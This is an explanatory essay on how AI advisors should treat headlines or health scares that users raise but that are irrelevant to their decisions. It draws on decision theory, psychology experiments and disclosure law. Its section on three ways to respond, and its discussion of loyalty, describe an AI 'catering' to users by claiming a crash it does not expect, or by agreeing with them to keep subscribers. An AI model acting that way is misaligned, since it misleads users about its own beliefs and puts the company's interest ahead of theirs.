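# Should an AI advisor engage with information it judges to be noise because its user cares about it?

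## When information is noise to an advisor but matters to the user

AI advisors are chatbots and assistants, such as ChatGPT, that people consult before making decisions about money, health and many other things. Users often bring up something they have read or heard, such as a market headline, a rumour about an employer or a story about a disease. Sometimes the advisor judges that the item is irrelevant to the decision, though the user clearly cares about it. The advisor can then leave the item out of its answer, discuss it and explain why the advice stays the same, or let it change the advice. Stockbrokers and doctors have long faced the same choice.

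Suppose an investor saving for a retirement 20 years away asks an AI advisor whether to keep most of her money in a stock-market fund. She mentions an alarming headline about a coming crash. Or suppose a patient in his thirties, healthy apart from some tiredness, asks which medical checks he needs this year. He has read about a rare disease that begins with tiredness, and he wonders whether he needs a scan. His chance of having the disease is very low, say 1 in 100,000.

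Many people ask AI about money and health. Practical advice is now the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1% (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026), up from 230 million in January (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*). OpenAI also reports that more than 200 million people a month ask about budgeting, investments and other money matters (*A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT*, 2026).

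Those totals come from a company announcing products, but independent surveys also find wide use. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health reason. Financial use is less common. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp) reports that 18% of Americans who sought financial guidance in the past year used AI for it, or 13% or 14% of all adults. Some users act on the information they get. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese), based on a survey from late 2025, found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider because of health information from an AI. None of these figures separates out questions prompted by a scare or a headline, so we don't know how common the two cases are.

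### What makes information noise

Noise here means information that should not change the decision at hand, given what the advisor already knows. The economist Fischer Black used the word similarly in *Noise* (1986), where he contrasted noise with information and argued that people who trade on noise as if it were information are wrong to expect a profit. Even true and important news can be noise in this sense. Black pointed out that once a share price reflects a piece of news, trading on that news is no better than trading on noise. When an investor reads a headline, the price may already reflect it, because many other traders have read it too.

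Decision theory has a more exact test, the value of information: the expected gain from deciding after seeing a piece of information instead of before. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces several ways of measuring that gain to work of the 1950s and 1960s, among them expected money, expected utility, and the most a person should pay to find out. In terms of expected utility, the formula is:

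VOI = E_s [ max_a E( U(a) | s ) ] − max_a E( U(a) )

Here *a* is an action, *s* is whatever the person might learn, and *U* is how well things turn out for her. The first term is the expected value of *U* if she sees *s* and then picks the best action given *s*. The second is the expected value if she has to pick now. If learning *s* takes no money, time or effort, the difference is never negative, because she can always ignore what she learns. It is zero when the same action is best whatever *s* turns out to be.

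The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example of information that has no value for a decision. A businessman thinks the next presidential election is relevant to whether he should buy a certain property. He considers what he would do if one party won and if the other did, and finds that he would buy either way, so he should buy now. The election is noise for this purchase, even though he may care a great deal about it.

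Suppose the investor's advisor puts the chance of a bad year in the market at 25%. Compared with selling and holding cash, keeping the fund leaves her 10 points better off in a good year and 15 points worse off in a bad one. Keeping it is the better choice as long as the chance of a bad year is below 40%, where the expected gain (0.6 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 15).

The headline's likelihood ratio determines how far it should move the 25% chance of a bad year. This ratio is how often such headlines appear before bad years divided by how often they appear before good ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a bad year, 1 to 3, by that ratio.

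| Likelihood ratio of the headline | Chance of a bad year after reading it | Expected gain from keeping the fund | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 3.75 points | Keep |
| 1.1 | 26.8% | 3.29 points | Keep |
| 2 | 40.0% | 0 | Either |
| 3 | 50.0% | −2.5 points | Sell |

A headline with a ratio of 1 is equally common before good and bad years, so it changes nothing. A headline with a ratio of 1.1 carries a little information, because a bad year is more likely after it than before, but it has no value for this decision. Suppose it appears before 55% of bad years and 50% of good ones. Keeping the fund is worth 3.29 points when the headline appears and 4.23 points when it doesn't. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is 3.75, the same as the investor could expect without looking at the news. If a headline with a ratio of 3 appears before 60% of bad years and 20% of good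 ones, she will see it 30% of the time, and selling each time will spare her an expected loss of 2.5 points, which gives the headline a value of 0.75 points.

So information can be slightly informative and still be noise for a decision. The patient's case works the same way with smaller numbers. If tiredness is twice as common in people with the rare disease as in people without it, his chance rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 50,000. If a scan is worth having only above 1 in 1,000, justifying one would take evidence about a hundred times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The article is not evidence about his body, since healthy people read it too.

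Whether information is noise depends on the decision and the person, though. Someone who needs the money for a house deposit in the spring might have good reason to sell at 26%, and for that person the headline with a ratio of 1.1 is not noise. Small pieces of information also add up. Eight such headlines, if independent, would together raise the chance of a bad year to 41.7%, enough to make selling the better choice. Eight reports of the same event should count only once, which is easy to forget while scrolling through a news feed. An AI can misjudge all this, and Black thought that even professional traders could never be sure whether they were trading on information or noise. But even an advisor that identifies noise correctly has to decide how to treat it.

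### Why people attend to it anyway

Black offered two reasons why people trade on noise: some enjoy trading, and others are surrounded by so much noise that they mistake it for information. The second reason may well apply to the investor. She mentions the headline because she thinks it bears on her question, and nobody has told her otherwise.

Her headline is also salient, meaning prominent in her mind whether or not it is informative. Fear and vividness are much of the reason. An article about one patient with a rare disease includes a name and a face, while nobody writes about the 99,999 people who don't have the disease. The way news reaches people can add to the effect. *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes inexperienced investors who rely on social media feeds for their market analysis, and algorithms that reward panic and hype. This is a journalist's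 description, not a measurement, but it suggests why the items that reach a user may be a poor sample of what matters.

People also want to understand things, whether or not they have a decision to make. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 25% of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms and 20% to understand lab results, while 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. The value of information is defined as the gain from making better choices, so it doesn't include the value of understanding for its own sake.

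It seems better here to limit *U* to money and health than to include the user's peace of mind. If *U* included it, almost any explanation that calms her would have some value. Black faced a similar choice with people who like to trade. He was willing to put that liking into the utility function because he found the evidence for it compelling, but he warned that once anything can go in, the idea that people maximise expected utility loses much of its content. If *U* covers only money and health, "noise" remains a claim about the decision, and the user's peace of mind can count separately as a reason to reply in a particular way.

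Some users also want to be heard. In Raynes and Maese's survey, 21% of people who had recently used AI for health information said they did so because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of adults use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. *State of the Prompt*, a Rutgers University study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by an opt-in panel of Americans, classed a fifth of health conversations as emotional support. Health's share of all conversations in that study peaks at about one in eight, around 5 and 6 in the morning. Some of those users are surely lying awake with worry, but the peak may partly reflect how few people ask about work at that hour.

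### Evidence about the world and evidence about the user

When the investor brings up her headline, the advisor learns what the headline says, which is weak evidence about the market, and that she is worried about it, which is evidence about her. An advisor can easily confuse the two. It might treat her fear as a reason to expect a crash, or it might dismiss the headline as noise without considering what her worry implies.

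The advisor can apply the same arithmetic to her worry as to the headline, but the unknown is now whether she will sell in a panic during the next crash. Suppose the advisor had put the chance of that at 10%, and that people who later panic are four times as likely to ask about alarming headlines as people who don't. Her question then raises the chance to about 31%. If the advisor would recommend a smaller share of stocks to anyone above 20%, her question has changed the right recommendation even though the headline did not. These figures are also invented, and in practice the ratio might be close to 1, because calm and curious people ask about the news too. The advisor can find out more by asking her what she did the last time the market fell.

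Her worry might lead to a panic sale, but it could also show that she tolerates less risk than she reported, or that she has a need she hasn't mentioned, such as a plan to draw on the money early. It would also help the advisor to know why the patient noticed this disease and not another. Perhaps he just happened to read the article, in which case his risk is unchanged. But if a cousin was just diagnosed with it, or he has a second symptom that embarrasses him, his risk might be well above 1 in 100,000, and the advisor would have to recalculate it.

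Some human advisors already use clients' questions in this way. InvestmentNews' *AI told this client when to retire. Mission Wealth's advisors disagreed* (2026) quotes Dannell Stuart, president of a Californian advisory firm, who finds it helpful when clients arrive with a plan from ChatGPT because it shows "what's on their mind". Stuart's advisors ask clients which prompts they used to learn what they care about most. Another of the firm's clients had asked an AI whether to sell an investment after its price fell, and the advisor recommended buying more because of its fundamentals. That answers the question about the investment but not how the client would cope with a further fall, which matters more if the client follows the advice.

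An AI advisor may have somewhat more reason than a human one to consider whether a user asking about money is under financial stress. Kemp found that 21% of financially stressed Americans who sought guidance had used AI, compared with 15% of those whose finances supported the life they wanted. The corresponding figures for professional advisors were 14% and 60%.

### Three ways to respond

The advisor's options look like this in the two cases.

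| Response | To the investor | To the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | "Keep the money in your current fund and go on paying in each month. Review the mix once a year." | "A blood pressure check is all you need this year. If the tiredness lasts another month, see your doctor." |
| Address it and keep the advice | "Headlines like that appear before good years almost as often as before bad ones, and you have 20 years to recover from a fall. Keep the money in your current fund." | "The disease you read about is very rare and tiredness has many commoner causes, so I would not have the scan. See your doctor if the tiredness lasts another month." |
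| Let it change the advice | "Since the thought of a crash troubles you this much, move a quarter of the fund into bonds. You will find a smaller fall easier to sit through." | "Since this disease is weighing on you, have the scan. A clear result should let you stop worrying about it." |

The consumer organisation Which? published an article for readers worried by a sell-off in AI stocks. It addressed their worry but advised that a temporary downturn didn't necessarily require them to do anything. It added that people who expect an investment to lag over the long term might consider selling it.

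An advisor *engages* with a user's concern by addressing it openly, whether or not the recommendation changes. It *caters* to the user if it changes the recommendation, or the stated reasons for it, to fit a belief it thinks is mistaken. Advising the investor to move partly into bonds is not catering if the advisor thinks she would otherwise sell in a panic, but it is if the advisor justifies the move by predicting a crash it doesn't expect. Telling her to keep the fund because the coming crash will be short is also catering, even though the recommendation stays the same.

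## The case for leaving the noise out

The simplest policy for an advisor is to discuss only what bears on the decision. If the investor's headline has zero value of information for her choice, a reply without it still contains everything she needs to choose well. This makes the headline optional, but to argue that the advisor should leave it out, one must also show that discussing it does some harm.

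### Discussing something gives it weight

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change people's beliefs, but it often does. In 1981 the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley asked people to predict how someone would behave. Some participants knew only a predictive fact, such as a group the person belonged to, while others also received details with no predictive value. The extra details made the predictions less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect.

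People act as if they average their evidence instead of adding it up. Suppose the investor has two reasons to keep her fund, its low fees and her 20 years to retirement, and rates the strength of each at 8 out of 10. If she then counts the headline as a third consideration with a strength of 0, the average falls from 8 to 5.3, even though she has learned nothing against the fund.

Researchers have since found the dilution effect among professionals and in other kinds of judgment. Eilifsen et al. (2017) cite several studies of auditors in *Mitigating the dilution effect in auditors judgments using a frequency response mode*, and McHugh and Igou (2025) extend the work to judgments of moral character in *The Moral Dilution Effect*. But the effect does not always appear. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart argue from two experiments that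 irrelevant details matter by changing how well a person seems to fit a category. Details that fit the category well can remove or even reverse the effect. A vivid account of a crash fits most people's picture of a dangerous market, so it might do more than dilute the investor's reasons for staying put.

People usually assume that a speaker mentions something because it is relevant, which may explain part of the effect. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* reports an experiment in which participants judged a product from favourable or unfavourable information, and adding irrelevant information weakened the influence of both. If people assume the same when they read advice, three paragraphs about the headline may lead the investor to think it matters, even if the advisor argues throughout that it doesn't.

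These experiments compare people who saw irrelevant information with people who didn't. The investor has already read her headline, and an advisor can't make her forget it by saying nothing. So the dilution effect is a good reason for an advisor not to introduce noise, but a weaker reason to ignore noise a user brings up.

A second group of experiments is closer to her situation because it concerns information that people want before they decide. Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, gave students hypothetical choices in two versions. In the simple version, students had all the facts from the start. In the uncertain version, one fact was missing, and students who chose to wait for it learned the same thing the first group had been told.

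One of these choices was about registering for a course. When students knew that a less popular professor would teach it, 82% chose to register and 18% declined. When they didn't yet know which professor would teach it, 56% chose to wait. After those who waited learned that it would be the less popular one, 29% had declined in total. The professor's identity should not have mattered to most students, but many who waited to learn it seem to have concluded that it did.

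The effect was larger when students played a loan officer considering a mortgage application. When they knew from the start that the applicant had an unpaid debt of $5,000, 29% approved the loan. Among students who first saw conflicting reports of a $5,000 and a $25,000 debt, 56% approved once the smaller figure turned out to be right. The effect depended on the other reported figure. Among students who waited to learn the correct amount, 72% approved when the alternative had been $25,000, but 29% did when it had been $1,000.

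Bastardi and Shafir then looked for the cause of the change by varying a problem about buying a half-price CD player. In every version, the student also faced a $90 bill for repairing an amplifier.

| What the student knew about the repair bill | Share who bought the CD player |
|---|---|
| Knew about it from the start | 91% |
| Read that it was uncertain, then learned of it before choosing | 75% |
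| Could wait to find out about it before choosing | 55% |
| Could wait because the shops were closed, and then learned of it | 77% |

Presenting the bill as an open question cut purchases by 16 points, and letting students wait for the answer cut them by another 20. Waiting had much less effect when the stated reason was that the shops were closed. The most important factor seems to be that people choose to look for a fact because they think it is relevant, and then use it because they looked for it.

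This is an argument against an advisor starting to investigate noise. If the advisor suggests waiting to see whether Friday's jobs figures explain the crash, the investor might act on figures she would otherwise have ignored. The patient could do the same with a test result. Princeton University describes a medical version of the experiment, in which Shafir and colleagues asked dialysis nurses whether they would donate a kidney to a relative. Of those who first decided to be tested for compatibility, 65% were willing, compared with 44% of those who knew from the start that they were suitable. These were mostly hypothetical choices, but the pattern appeared in enough different settings to take seriously. It doesn't count against telling the user that the information is irrelevant, since nobody in these experiments was told that about the missing fact.

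### Following the news and explaining it

Attention to news can also affect how people invest. Someone buying shares has thousands of companies to choose from, while someone selling usually considers only the few she owns. At one large discount brokerage, the average household held about four. Barber and Odean (2008), in *All That Glitters*, reasoned that buyers would deal with having so many choices by picking shares that had caught their eye, so news should affect buying more than selling.

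Barber and Odean tested this with trading records from three brokerages and 43 professional money managers. They measured purchases minus sales, divided by all trades. At the largest brokerage, with 665,533 investors, the figure was −1.84% for companies that were not in the news that day and 16.17% for companies that were, which means purchases rose from about 49 to 58 in every 100 trades. At the large discount brokerage, it rose from 2.70% to 9.35%. The gap was wider when they compared stocks by how heavy trading was relative to normal, which they consider a better sign of attention than that day's news. For customers of the discount brokerage, the figure was −18.15% for the 10% of stocks with the lightest trading by this measure and 29.5% for the 5% with the heaviest. The professionals tended to do the opposite, buying more on quiet days.

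Barber and Odean report further analysis suggesting that investors do not benefit from buying stocks because they are in the news. Odean had earlier found that the stocks customers of a discount brokerage bought went on to do worse than the ones they sold, even before trading costs. This fits Black's point about news that prices already reflect.

But the investor in our example owns a fund and is wondering whether to sell it. Barber and Odean studied individual shares, and the investors in their study didn't become net sellers on bad news. At the discount brokerage, when a company was in the news on a day its price fell, the imbalance was 17.39% towards buying. So the study is good evidence that news leads people to trade for poor reasons, but it is little help in predicting whether a frightening headline will make her sell.

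An advisor that discusses market news is also likely to use it to explain market movements, and the explanation may be wrong. In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) measured how much of the market's movement news can account for. They forecast seven monthly series, including industrial production, inflation and interest rates, from past values and treated the forecast errors as news. This news accounted for about a fifth of the variance in stock returns between 1926 and 1985. Looser methods raised the share to about a third, but it was hard to get much further.

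To test whether wars, elections and other events that don't show up in monthly statistics explained the rest, Cutler and colleagues looked at 49 major events from 1941 to 1987, choosing only those that the *New York Times* had reported as affecting the market. The market moved by an average of 1.46% on those days, compared with 0.56% on all days. That difference is real, but too small to explain the rest, because news on that scale is rare. They also listed the 50 largest daily moves since 1946 alongside the newspaper's explanations. Some were convincing, such as President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955. For a fall of 6.73% in September 1946, the newspaper reported "no basic reason for the assault on prices". Cutler and colleagues judged that on most of the 50 days, the news given as the cause was not particularly important.

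Financial journalism looks somewhat better in more recent work. For *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021) had people read next-day newspaper articles about all 1,179 days between 1900 and 2023 on which the US market rose or fell by at least 2.5%. The articles gave no identifiable reason for 17% of these jumps, and over the past 90 years that share has fallen from about 35% to 10%. In a small random sample of ordinary days, a larger share of articles, 43%, gave no reason for the market's move.

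Baker and colleagues measured whether journalists could name a cause for the jumps, but not whether the news justified their size. The older result still seems to hold on that question. CBS News' *What moves stock prices?* describes a later update by the economist Bradford Cornell, who found it at least as hard as before to connect the largest moves to sufficiently important news.

An advisor that explains every market move will often be inventing the explanation. Human advisors do offer such explanations. InvestmentNews' *Help clients stomach scary market headlines, or pay the price* (2016) describes a firm that wrote to all its clients during a market fall, attributing the fall to expectations about the Chinese economy and assuring them that the nerves would "inevitably" pass. The explanation may have been right, but a client who accepts it has a new reason to follow news about China. The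 same article quotes Jay Mooreland, a financial planner, who warns that people who focus on short-term news end up micromanaging their investments and selling low. An AI advisor can write a fluent explanation of any day's prices on request, even when nobody knows the cause. It could also admit that nobody knows, so this is an argument against false explanations more than against discussing headlines.

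### Limited attention

Even accurate comments can do harm if there are too many of them. Doctors who see constant computer warnings can stop noticing the important ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) presents a mathematical model of when an AI assistant should speak if the user is to keep listening.

In the model, a user makes a series of decisions, each of which is right or wrong. Some situations are familiar to her and others are not. Each time, the assistant can give advice or stay silent. It can see how familiar the situation is and whether she decided correctly, but not how engaged she is, so it has to infer that from her decisions. Her engagement, written θ, is the probability that she follows advice when she gets it. It changes as follows, where η sets the speed of change:

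- If she gets advice but would have been right without it, θ falls to θ(1 − η).
- If the advice saves her from a mistake, θ rises to θ + (1 − θ)η.
- If she makes a mistake, either because she ignored the advice or because there was none, θ rises by the same rule.
- If the assistant stays silent and she is right, θ does not change.

Steyvers and Mayer set η at 0.3, so each redundant piece of advice cuts a user's engagement by 30%. After three of them, a user who started fully engaged, at 1, is down to 0.34. If she then meets an unfamiliar problem that she would get right 30% of the time alone, advice raises her chance to only about 54%. If the assistant had kept quiet earlier, she would have followed the advice and been certain to get the problem right.

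The best policy looks several steps ahead and weighs the gain from each piece of advice against the later loss of engagement. In a simulation of 100 decisions, this policy mostly stayed silent in familiar situations, and the user was right 91% of the time, compared to 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. The user was simulated, and the model assumes the advice is never wrong.

The model supports silence only where the user would have decided well anyway. When Steyvers and Mayer lowered the user's unaided accuracy in familiar situations from 100% to 80%, the best policy was to give advice every time. An investor who is calmly reading the news may need no comment on it, but if a headline has nearly led her to sell, a comment could prevent a mistake. The user in the model also never asks a question, so the model can't account for the harm of leaving one unanswered.

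Leaving out detail can help within a single piece of advice too. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 loan specialists to judge real loan applications, with a small bonus for each correct decision. Each specialist judged ten applications with no AI, ten with an AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, and thirty with only whether the estimate was above or below a threshold, ten each at thresholds of 30%, 50% and 70%.

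With the 50% threshold, specialists were right 74% of the time, 4 points more than with the full estimate and 6 points more than with no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full estimate. The threshold helped because people don't weigh numbers perfectly. A specialist who sees an estimate of 55% might reject the applicant, although approval is the better bet. If he learns only that the estimate is above 50%, he treats this applicant like the ones at 80% or 90% and approves the loan. The other two thresholds did no better than the full estimate, so a simplified message helps only if the threshold is in the right place.

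This suggests that an advisor could respond to a slightly informative headline with only a recommendation. Telling the investor that the chance of a bad year has risen from 25% to 26.8% might be accurate, but she could easily overreact, and "keep the fund" is all she needs for the decision. However, Dreyfuss and Hoong told their specialists what the threshold was and how the AI worked, so the specialists knew they were seeing a simplified message. A user whose question isn't addressed in the reply doesn't know whether the advisor has simplified anything.

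### When the user has asked about it

If the investor had asked only whether to keep her fund, these arguments would make a good case for not raising the headline. An app that notified her about every alarming story would give weight to noise, encourage her to trade and use up attention she might need for a warning about fees or fraud. But she did mention the headline. If the advisor answers only "keep the fund", that settles her decision, and she may infer that it took the headline into account, but she may also infer that it missed the news or would rather not talk about it.

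Silence works even less well for the patient, because he wants to know whether he needs a scan. If the advisor recommends a blood pressure check and leaves the scan out, he can't tell whether it considered the scan and rejected it or never considered it. People assume that others will mention what is relevant, so he will expect a reply to his question and look for a reason when he doesn't get one. Silence also doesn't stop him from pursuing useless information, since he can book the scan himself.

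A defender of silence can reply that one line is enough, such as "That headline doesn't change my advice" or "You don't need a scan for this." Such a line shows that the advisor has read the question, without offering a theory about the market or giving the user something to wait for. It takes little attention to read, and a user who wants the reasons can ask for them.

This is a sensible reply, but it gives up the original rule. The advisor now includes a line about the headline because the investor cares about it, even though the headline is irrelevant to her decision. If her interest justifies one sentence, it could justify three, and the right number depends on how much the extra sentences help her.

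One line may also fail to persuade. In *Intentionally "Biased"*, Dietvorst and Simonsohn argue that people deliberately use information they are supposed to ignore, although persuasion can stop them. If people use such information on purpose, they presumably think it is relevant, and telling them to disregard it doesn't address that belief. The investor may well think her headline predicts a crash. To change her mind, the advisor would probably have to explain why it doesn't.

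## The case for answering the concern without changing the advice

An advisor can explain to the investor why her headline is noise, including what it does and doesn't change, and still recommend what it would have recommended if she had never seen it. Research can test whether clients trust such an answer or make better decisions because of it, but there is also a case in principle for giving it. Much of that case comes from the law and ethics of professional advice, where judges and regulators have long had to decide what advisors owe to people who know less than they do.

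### Care and loyalty

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in someone else's interest. Lawyers and trustees have one, and in the United States so do investment advisers. *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) sets out how the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, interprets the advisers' duty.

The duty of care requires an adviser to give advice in the client's best interest, so the adviser must first understand her objectives. With an ordinary investor, that means asking about her finances, experience and goals, and considering whether she is able and willing to bear an investment's risk. If the relationship continues, the adviser generally has to update this information as her circumstances change. The duty of loyalty forbids the adviser to put its own interests ahead of hers. It must remove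 any conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for her to give informed consent.

The SEC describes the duty as a requirement "to adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends". The principal is the person the advisor acts for, here the investor. The advisor should adopt her goal of a comfortable retirement in 20 years, but it doesn't have to adopt her belief that the headline predicts a crash, which is a belief about how to reach that goal. If the advisor thinks she is wrong, selling the fund because of the headline would put her belief ahead of her goal.

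The user's worry still matters under the duty of care because it is evidence about her, and an advisor that ignores it may be working from an outdated picture of her. The duty of loyalty matters if the advisor earns money by keeping her happy. A company that charges a monthly subscription has a reason to let its chatbot agree with her, and if the advice changes for that reason, the company has put its interests ahead of hers.

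The wider law of agency covers anyone who agrees to act for another person (the principal) and under that person's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) come from a summary of this law that US courts often follow, although it is not a statute. An agent's basic duty is to act loyally for the principal's benefit. Section 8.11 of the full Restatement also requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that are material to its duties, or that it has reason to know the principal would want, unless this would break a stronger duty to someone else.

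A principal's wish to have a fact can be reason enough for the advisor to provide it. The investor already knows the headline, but she doesn't know that such headlines appear before good years almost as often as before bad ones, and she would presumably want to know that.

### What counts as material

Materiality is the legal test of whether information matters enough to require disclosure. US securities law and British medical law define it differently, and the difference affects how an advisor should treat a worried client.

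The American version depends on what would matter to a reasonable investor. The US Supreme Court case *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) concerned a proposal by TSC's board to sell all the company's assets to another company, National, which already owned 34% of TSC and had five nominees on its board. A shareholder sued because the document sent to shareholders for their approval of the sale had left out facts about National's control and about whether the terms were favourable. A lower court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this too broad, because companies afraid of lawsuits could bury their shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Bracewell's *Materiality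 in Review* (2024), a law firm's guide, quotes the court's other formulation, that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

The court required only that the fact would have carried real weight in the shareholder's thinking, even without proof that it would have changed anyone's vote. This makes materiality broader than the value of information. A headline with a likelihood ratio of 1.9 would raise the investor's chance of a bad year from 25% to 38.8%. She should still keep the fund, so the headline is noise, but her expected gain from keeping it falls from 3.75 points to 0.3. A reasonable investor would want to know how close the decision is now. An advisor that mentions only what changes the decision will therefore sometimes omit material facts.

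Even weak evidence can pass the test. The law firm Proskauer describes a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a drug manufacturer's argument that reports of side effects should count as material only if they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. But a headline with a ratio of 1.1 would probably fail, however frightened the investor is, because the test is objective.

In British medical law, the individual's concerns count. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court heard the case of Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. For diabetic women, the chance that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth is 9–10%. Montgomery's doctor did not mention this risk. The doctor thought a grave injury to the baby was very unlikely. She also thought most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean,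 which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he developed cerebral palsy from lack of oxygen.

Montgomery had told her doctor more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The doctor said she would have explained the risk if Montgomery had asked about specific risks, and the Scottish courts agreed that a general worry created no duty to explain. The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that people who know little about a risk can't ask precise questions about it, so they "express their anxiety in more general terms", even though they most need the information.

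Under the court's test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second part comes from an Australian case about a patient who was blind in one eye, faced a risk of losing sight in the other, and had asked anxiously about risks. The court added that a doctor can't judge whether a risk is material from percentages alone, because the answer also depends on how the risk would affect the patient's life and what alternatives the patient has.

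### From disclosing risks to discussing noise

Montgomery was worried about a real risk of nearly one in ten, and the court concluded that she would probably have chosen a caesarean if she had known of it. The risk wasn't noise, so the case doesn't by itself show that an advisor must discuss noise.

The UK Supreme Court also limited the duty in a later case, *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A cardiologist had not offered anti-inflammatory drugs to a man admitted with chest pains. He had no pain when she saw him and no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, the inflammation around the heart that the drugs might have treated. He died the day after he left hospital, and his family argued that she should have told him the drugs were an option. The court rejected the claim because a responsible body of medical opinion supported her judgment that the drugs were not a reasonable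 option.

The judges explained the rule with an example. Suppose a condition has ten possible treatments and the doctor, supported by responsible medical opinion, judges that four are reasonable. She must tell the patient about all four, including those she wouldn't recommend, but she can leave out the other six. Among other reasons, the judges said that a doctor should not have to offer an alternative she considers unsuitable, and that a patient who hears about every conceivable treatment may understand less.

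The scan in our example looks like one of the six. A doctor who thought the scan unreasonable at odds of 1 in 50,000 would have no duty to mention it. But the patient brought it up himself, and the court was describing what doctors should do by default, when the patient hasn't asked for more or less information.

The duty to answer a question is older than the duty to volunteer risks. In *Sidaway*, the 1985 case from which *Montgomery* departed, the judges gave doctors much more freedom to decide what to disclose. But one of them said that a doctor who is asked about specific risks must answer truthfully and as fully as the patient requires. In *Montgomery*, an expert witness who defended the doctor's silence accepted that the doctor would have had to answer if asked about risks.

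In criticizing the older law, the UK Supreme Court pointed out that if medical opinion alone decides what patients should hear, it is hard to see why a patient's question should make any difference, since wanting to know something doesn't change medical opinion. The duty to answer makes sense only if the patient's right to decide also counts. Similarly, the investor's interest in the headline doesn't make it more informative, so an advisor that discusses only informative things has no reason to answer her. But an advisor that regards the decision as hers has a reason to answer, because she can't take its view of the headline into account without knowing it.

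An advisor with a duty to disclose risks should also tell a client what it thinks of anything she raises, but it needn't discuss every irrelevant item it comes across. The ethical case for this is stronger than the legal one, because courts award damages for harm, and an advisor that ignores an irrelevant headline will rarely cause harm that anyone could prove.

### Which duties bind an AI advisor

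Most of these rules apply to people and companies, and only one clearly covers some automated advisors.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Does it bind an AI advisor today? |
|---|---|---|
| Investment adviser's fiduciary duty (SEC) | Firms and individuals who count as investment advisers under US law | Yes for registered "robo-advisers"; unclear for general chatbots |
| Agent's duty to provide information (Restatement) | Anyone who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control | Not the software itself; possibly the company that runs it |
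| Disclosure to shareholders (*TSC*) | Companies and others asking shareholders for their votes | No, a model only |
| Disclosure to patients (*Montgomery*, *McCulloch*) | Doctors and, with adjustments, other healthcare providers | Not a general chatbot; probably a clinic that uses AI to advise its patients |

Robo-advisers are automated services that recommend or manage investments. The SEC says that those registered with it owe their clients the same fiduciary duty as any other adviser. Clients can't waive this duty entirely, and a contract clause stating that the adviser is not a fiduciary conflicts with the law.

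General chatbots are a harder case. US law defines an investment adviser roughly as someone in the business of advising others about securities for pay, and the company behind a chatbot can argue that it sells a general writing and research tool. The SEC's interpretation also leaves open how far the law applies to impersonal advice, meaning advice that isn't presented as meeting the needs of specific individuals, such as a newspaper column. A reply that takes account of the investor's fund and her 20 years to retirement seems much more personal, whatever the chatbot's terms of service say.

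Agency requires both sides to agree, and an AI system cannot agree because it is not a legal person. A user who only asks for an opinion has not clearly appointed an agent either. The company's position might be different if its AI had permission to trade in the user's account.

Legal scholars disagree about whether to extend fiduciary duties further. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argued that online companies that collect a lot of data about their users should owe them duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the directors of such companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman suggest that designers should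 first identify a system's principals and determine their best interests, then build the system to serve those interests loyally and carefully.

Khan and Pozen's objection is serious for AI advisors, since a company may earn more from a chatbot that pleases its users than from one that corrects them. But they object to relying on the law to make companies loyal, and loyalty could still be the right standard for the advice itself. Developers can adopt that standard voluntarily in the documents that describe how their models should behave.

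### The argument from honesty

Honesty gives an advisor a reason to address the user's concern, whatever the advisor's legal status. If the advisor believes the headline is noise, it can be honest by telling her so and keeping its advice the same. Saying nothing would withhold that belief from someone who has asked for it, and recommending bonds because of a crash it doesn't expect would misrepresent what it believes.

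A doctor isn't lying when she doesn't list the diseases a patient doesn't have, but her silence can mislead a patient who has asked about a particular disease. An advisor's silence can likewise mislead a user who has raised a concern. Candour means saying what one believes without being pressed, including the unwelcome part, which here is that the user has been worrying about something that doesn't matter to the decision.

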